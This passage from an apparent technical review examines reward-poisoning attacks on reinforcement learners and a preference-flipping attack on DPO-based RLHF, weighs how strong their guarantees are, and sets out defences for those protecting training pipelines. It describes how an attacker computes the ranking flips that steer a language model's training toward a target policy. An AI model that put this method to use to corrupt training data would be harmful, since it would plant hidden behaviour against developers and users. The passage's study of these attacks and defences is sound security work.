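Several later attacks need no model of the environment. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Zeng and Singh present two attacks that make a learner perform badly without knowledge of its algorithm or the environment's dynamics. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) extends this work to attacks that steer the learner toward a target policy. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the attacker adjusts the reward for each action according to how close it is to the target action. Xu and Singh give conditions under which the attack is efficient and report that it led state-of-the-art learners to various target policies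 on a limited budget. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues implemented their baseline from a 2025 paper by Xu and Singh.

An attacker can skip estimation if it can make large changes. In any environment with a reward range of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, a single departure from the target policy can gain at most $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. Subtracting slightly more than 5 from the reward for every other action therefore makes the target policy best, whatever the transition probabilities are. In the two-state example, this is about 19 times the necessary 0.265. Over 10,000 off-target steps, the changes add up to about 50,000, compared with about 20 billion for the exploration stage of U2 in the same example. Estimation is mainly worthwhile when such large changes are impossible, for instance because rewards have to stay in a plausible range. A learner's regret bound may also fail when rewards are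 so far outside the range the learner was designed for.

Attacks on stored data also avoid much of the problem. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims the first black-box reward poisoning attack in this setting. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker flips some of people's rankings of response pairs. The attacker knows the data and the features, so it does not need to estimate an environment.

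The 2026 attack targets Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on the rankings without first fitting a reward model. The paper assumes a log-linear policy, whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. Flipping ranking $i$ then changes the gradient of the training loss by $o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$, where $o_i = \pm1$ is the original ranking, $\beta$ is a fixed setting of DPO and $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. This vector doesn't depend on the policy's current weights, so the attacker can calculate it in advance. The attacker then looks for the smallest set of flips whose vectors cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. No single flip can change the gradient by more than $2\beta$, so the attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips.

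In one test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, two algorithms each found the correct seven flips. The poisoned policy was about 0.224 away from the clean one. In the tests on this dataset, the poisoned policy was only about 0.012 away from the intended one. But the researchers had created each target by choosing the flips first, so a solution always existed. The tests show that the algorithms can recover a planted attack, but not how often attackers could reach a target they chose themselves.

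The table shows what the attacker learns from data in each case.

| Attack | What the attacker estimates | Does it model transitions? | Learners tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Value of the current policy; the policy itself if hidden | No | Four policy-gradient learners; SAC in an extension |
| Xu and colleagues | A compressed summary of policy and environment | Yes, but only to train the summary | Three tabular and three deep learners |
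| Li and colleagues | False rewards and action values, from samples | No | Q-learning |
| Foley and colleagues, black-box test | Training gradients, from a substitute agent | No | PPO |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | Nothing about an environment | No | Log-linear DPO |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Features, reward weights and transitions | Yes | LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB |

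### What the tests leave out

No experiment on the three main systems gave the attacker a model of the wrong kind. Suppose the attacker in the two-state example can't distinguish X from Y. It would notice that "go" gives 0.1 more reward than "stay", but miss the benefit of reaching Y more often. With a safety margin of 0.05 it would subtract 0.15, well short of the 0.265 needed, and more data wouldn't help. Researchers could test for this by hiding part of the state from the attacker, or by giving it a network too small to predict the environment well.

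The tests also don't show how success depends on the amount of data. Li and colleagues' attacker receives every state and action at every iteration, and Xu and colleagues' attacker practises on hundreds of training runs. Sun and colleagues' attacker has only the learner's own experience, which is more realistic, but they don't report how accurate the critic has to be. A plot of success against the number of observed steps could be compared with the sample sizes in the theorems.

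The range of learners is also narrow. Xu and colleagues tested the most varied set, but they assume that the learner is unaware of the attack and trains as usual. Sun and colleagues' black-box attacker always knew which algorithm the learner used, so there is no evidence on what happens if it imitates PPO when the learner uses A2C.

Small samples cannot rule out frequent failures. Even if all five of Li and colleagues' runs succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and that bound covers only repeated runs in the same maze. Foley and colleagues are unusual in publishing a case where their own attack didn't work. Without more such reports, nobody can tell how many environments and learners other researchers tried before they found the ones in their papers.

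## Why proofs are rare, and what a defender can conclude

Experiments don't establish what happens in untested environments or with untested learners. A proof could cover those cases, but it has to account for everything from the attacker's first observation to the rewards the learner receives.

### Five steps from data to a successful attack

1. **Coverage.** The data include enough visits to every state and action whose value the attack depends on.
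2. **Error bound.** The attacker knows how far its estimates may be from the truth, with a stated probability.
3. **Perturbation.** The planned changes make $\pi^\dagger$ best in every environment that is still compatible with the data.
4. **Learning.** The learner keeps its regret bound while it trains on the poisoned rewards, even if the attacker revises them along the way.
5. **Implementation.** The code delivers the changes that the theorem describes.

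| Step | U2 | LCB-H | 2026 linear MDP attack | Neural attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Proof, for accurate learners and environments where every policy visits every state | Proof; the attacker gathers data by substituting actions | Assumption | Open |
| Error bound | Proof, for average rewards and transition frequencies | Proof, for action values | Proof, for ridge regression with enough coverage | Open |
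| Perturbation | Proof | Proof, if the target action is never the worst | Assumption of a positive margin; an error about clipping | Open |
| Learning | Assumption that several known algorithms meet | Assumption; separate proof for UCB-H | Assumption | Open |
| Implementation | Open; no simulations | Simulations in small environments | Code that departs from the theorem | Direct tests, with no theorem to compare |

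If each step has a proved failure probability of at most 2 per cent, the whole attack fails at most 10 per cent of the time. A step that is only assumed to succeed has no such bound. The probability of $1-4\delta$ in the 2026 theorem therefore applies only where the theorem's conditions hold, and nobody has estimated how often they do.

U2's proof of coverage shows how much a single step can require. The coin-flip rewards force an accurate learner to try every action, and Rakhsha and colleagues prove how often. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of times a learner tries a given action in a given state is at least

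$$\frac{g^2}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{0.02\,\ell^2}{\ln(8/\delta)+1.34\,\ell},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{\delta}{4\beta}.$$

Here $g$ is the smallest share of time that any policy using the action spends in the relevant state. The learner finishes within $\alpha$ of the best score, except with probability $\beta$. If $g = 0.1$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the learner takes the action at least 238 times. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 instead, the bound falls to about two. If the attacker can't bound $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it has no guarantee of coverage.

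### Why neural networks make the error bound hard

U2 and LCB-H keep a table with one entry for each state and action, and each entry approaches its true value with more visits. The 2026 attack replaces the table with a vector of weights, and its error bounds hold only if the rewards and transitions are linear in the attacker's features.

With a neural network, the attacker usually has no such starting point. The network may be unable to represent the true environment, or training may settle on poor weights, and more data of the same kind may fix neither problem. Suppose the errors in a network's next-state probabilities always add up to 0.02. In the two-state example, the simulation lemma then guarantees only that the error in a policy's value is at most 0.45, which is larger than the gain of 0.265 the attacker is trying to measure. The attacker could account for this error if it knew the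 figure of 0.02, but for a real system it generally doesn't.

The data also depend on earlier decisions by both the learner and the attacker. This does little harm when the model is a table, because each visit to "go" still gives a fresh draw of the next state, and standard concentration bounds allow for the dependence. When the model is a neural network, all predictions share the same weights, so training improves the predictions for common actions at the expense of rare ones, and a successful attack makes the non-target actions rare.

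Suppose the learner now goes in only 1 per cent of the records. If a network's estimate of the reward for going is 0.5 too high and its other estimates are right, its average error is 0.005. The attacker would think the model was excellent, although it is badly wrong about the one action whose reward the attacker needs to change.

### Why the learner's regret bound may not survive

No known regret bound covers learners such as PPO or a deep Q-network on tasks like LunarLander. Without one, the attacker can't prove a limit on the number of off-target steps, even if it has computed the false rewards correctly. Good results on the original task don't guarantee that the learner will do as well with the false rewards, which may be harder to learn from.

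Changing the rewards during training causes trouble even for learners that do have a regret bound. Suppose a learner's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the attacker divides training into $K$ equal phases, each with its own false rewards. If the learner started afresh in each phase, its total regret would be

$$K\sqrt{T/K}=\sqrt{KT}.$$

Over a million steps, the bound is 1,000 for one phase and 10,000 for 100 phases. If the attacker revised the rewards at every step, the bound would equal the number of steps and guarantee nothing. Most learners also don't restart when the rewards change, so their averages still include rewards that no longer apply.

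This affects the 2026 proof even before the switch to Stage 2. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues apply an ordinary regret bound once the attacker freezes the Stage 1 rewards, arguing that earlier data can only help the learner. That is true of transition data, which the attacker does not change. But the attacker was revising the rewards until the freeze, so a learner that estimates rewards from all its data begins the frozen phase with misleading averages. Applying the regret bound therefore requires an extra argument to account for the old rewards.

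### Is "mainly empirical" too strong?

U2 and LCB-H have proofs, which is an obvious objection to calling the guarantees for these attacks mainly empirical. Rakhsha and colleagues contrast their "theoretically sound" attack with the empirical work on VA2C-P.

These proofs cover only environments small enough for the attacker to list every state. Liu and Lai acknowledge this limit for their own results.

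MountainCar shows how restrictive this is. The car's state is its position and velocity, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 states. If U2 needed 5.5 billion visits per state-action pair, as in the two-state example, exploration would take more than $10^{14}$ steps even with only two actions. The intervals would also introduce error, since the car behaves differently at the two ends of an interval. U2's theorem would not apply anyway, because a car that never accelerates stays at the bottom of the valley and doesn't visit every state.

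The objection therefore holds for small finite environments, and the reply holds for the systems in most deep reinforcement learning experiments. "Primarily empirical" may even overstate the evidence for the black-box version of the 2026 attack, since the paper reports no separate success rates for it. Broader proofs may still be possible. For linear MDPs, the most obvious missing pieces are a penalty that works in directions without data and a regret bound for learners whose rewards change.

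### What a success or a failure tells a defender

A defender can learn from an attack even if no theorem guarantees that it works. If the attack makes a learner follow the target policy when it otherwise would not have, the system is vulnerable to anyone with the same access. An attack that needs control of the wind and hundreds of practice runs is a serious concern for a company that trains its robots in a shared simulator, but less of one for a company whose simulator no outsider can reach.

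A defender can conclude much less from a failed attack, because there are always other attacks to try. Even the same attack could succeed later. If 20 independent attempts all fail, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made ten further attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

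The conditions of an attack theorem are sufficient for the proof, but an attack may work without meeting them. In the two-state example, U2 stops exploring after about 5.5 billion visits to each state-action pair, whereas a plug-in attack with a safety margin of 0.05 usually works after about 4,700. A defender who assumed that an attacker needs billions of observations here would overestimate the requirement by a factor of about a million.

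### What "non-attackable" means

The 2026 black-box algorithm returns "Non-attackable" whenever one of its checks fails. In Remark 5.2, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues limit this result to their own construction, to the chosen set of states and to the available data. An attack might still succeed in the same environment if it used a different set of states, chose from a wider range of false rewards or changed over time.

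The result can even depend on how long the attacker plans to continue. Certification takes roughly 32,000 episodes by the earlier estimate. In a run of a million episodes, Stage 1 is far shorter than that, so the algorithm returns "Non-attackable". In the same environment, a run of more than a billion episodes could make Stage 1 long enough. A defender therefore can't treat the first result as a safety certificate, because it reflects the attacker's schedule.

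A negative $\epsilon^*$ in the white-box attackability test is stronger evidence, because it means at least one no-regret learner resists every attack that uses little manipulation. It still doesn't guarantee that a particular system will resist those attacks.

The resistant learner in the proof is a modified version of LSVI-UCB. The original algorithm has a regularisation term of 1, which pulls its estimates slightly towards zero, but in the proof this term is $4HS\sqrt{dt}$ in episode $t$. With ten steps, 20 states and ten features, it reaches about 2.5 million after a million episodes. Feature vectors have a length of at most 1, so the term outweighs all the data collected so far, in every direction. The modified learner still has sublinear regret, but the bound grows like $T^{3/4}$. A defender who runs the original algorithm can't rely on this proof, even though the paper describes the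 resistant learner as standard.

The defender also rarely knows which target policy the attacker wants, and targets that reach different states need separate tests. Finally, a robust result doesn't establish how large the attack cost would be. A cost proportional to $T$ could still be only 0.001 per episode, which is low enough for many attackers.

### Proving safety when each change is small

A defender can sometimes prove that no attack within a given limit will work. For Q-learning, no attack succeeds if each reward change stays within a threshold $\Delta_1$, even if the attacker knows the environment and can see the learner's Q-table. The threshold grows with the gap between the best action and the next best, so Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps.

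In the two-state example, the threshold is only about 0.010. To make the learner safe against changes of 0.1, the defender would have to widen the gap from 0.199 to 2 by raising the reward for "go" from 0.6 to about 3.0. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the threshold tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker can't make its changes ten times as large.

The threshold is hard to determine because it depends on the true optimal action values, and someone who already knew those would have little reason to train a learner. A defender may be able to estimate them in a trusted simulator, but any error in the estimate carries over to the certificate, just as it does to an attack.

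### Proving a return when the method of attack is known

Other defenders accept that the attacker may have changed the rewards and look for a policy that still does reasonably well. One example, cited by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, is *Defense against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023). The defender in that paper assumes that the attacker made the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead by a certain margin, and then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over all the true rewards that could have led to the poisoned ones.

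The two-state example shows why this can work. Suppose the attacker may change all three rewards, minimises the sum of the squared changes and wants a margin of 0.1 in the scaled score. The poisoned rewards are then about 0.69 for "stay", 0.46 for "go" and 0.95 for Y, instead of 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The smallest change is always proportional to the difference between the two policies' shares of time, so the defender knows its direction but not its size. The true rewards must be

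$$\big(0.69,\ 0.46,\ 0.95\big)+c\,\big(-0.917,\ 0.690,\ 0.228\big)\quad\text{for some } c\ge 0.$$

A larger $c$ makes staying worse and going better. If the learner chooses to go on 53 per cent of its visits to X, the two effects cancel, and its true score is 0.651 whatever $c$ is. No other policy has a better worst case. The target policy's true score is 0.541 and the best policy's is 0.724, so the defender recovers about 60 per cent of the score it would otherwise lose to the attack.

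The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed method of attack. If the attacker lowers only the reward for "go", as U2 does, the defender faces a different set of possible true rewards, in which the lowest reward for going is the one the learner sees. A defender who plans for the worst case would therefore choose to stay, which is what the attacker wants.

An attacker who works from estimates is also unlikely to make the exact minimum change. With several non-target actions, estimation errors would leave some further behind the target action than others, so a defender looking for actions that trail by exactly the attacker's margin would miss some of the altered rewards. Banihashem and colleagues also treat the case where the defender doesn't know the margin, but the defender must still assume something about how the attacker chose the changes.

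### Proving a return when the total change is limited

In corruption-robust learning, the defender assumes a limit $C$ on the total change the attacker makes, or proves a bound that gets worse as $C$ grows. Neither approach requires an assumption about the attacker's method. Suppose a bandit has two arms that always pay 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker wants the learner to choose the first. The learner picks the arms equally often. After $n$ picks of each, a total change of $C$ can shift the difference between their averages by at most $C/n$, so the learner drops an arm only when the other arm's average is higher by more than $C/n$.

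Suppose the attacker's limit is $C = 1{,}000$. If the attacker stays within it, the learner never drops the better arm. It drops the worse arm after picking it at most about 20,000 times and losing 0.1 each time, so its regret is at most about 2,000. Algorithms for noisy rewards and for environments with several states are more complicated, but their bounds often have a similar form, with ordinary regret plus a term that grows with $C$.

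This protection reduces the learner's reward even when nobody attacks, because the learner still picks the worse arm about 10,000 times and loses 1,000 in total reward. An attacker who can exceed the limit still succeeds. If the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each reward of the better arm, the learner drops that arm after about 10,000 picks. By then the attacker has changed the rewards by a total of about 2,000 and never has to change them again. Doubling $C$ doubles the total change this attack requires, but also doubles the learner's loss when there is no attack.

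By the definition Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use, every no-regret learner in an attackable linear MDP can be successfully attacked at a total cost of $o(T)$. A defender who wants the attacker's cost to grow in proportion to $T$ must therefore give up the no-regret property, change the environment or restrict the attacker. One useful restriction is to make the attacker commit to its changes before it sees the learner's action, as in the bandit setting of Lykouris and colleagues.

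### Is hiding the environment a dependable defence?

Rakhsha and colleagues note that results for fully informed attackers may exaggerate the danger, since a defender could keep the environment secret. But U2 shows that secrecy alone can't prevent an efficient attack on a long enough sequence of learners.

In a shorter sequence of learners, secrecy does help, because U2's exploration requires a lot of poisoning and is easy to notice. In the two-state example, the coin-flip rewards lower the average reward in Y from 1 to 0.5. A defender who knows the normal average and noise level would see the average fall four standard errors below normal within 64 visits. U2's theorem assumes that nobody reacts to such signs.

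An attacker who only watches gives no such warning. Each competent learner provides little information about the target policy because it chooses "stay" less and less often, but every new learner has to try "stay" before it can reject it. If each tries it 50 times, the attacker can collect the 4,700 visits required for a plug-in attack by watching 94 learners. A platform that trains a separate agent for each customer could produce that much data in a day. The risk therefore depends on how many interactions outsiders can see, which the defender can limit more easily than it can keep customers from learning how the system works.

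Keeping the environment hidden does not help against an attacker who can skip estimation by making very large changes to the rewards. The defender can block this by rejecting implausible rewards. The attacker then has to keep rewards within the normal range, which requires good estimates, and these are harder to get when the environment is hidden.
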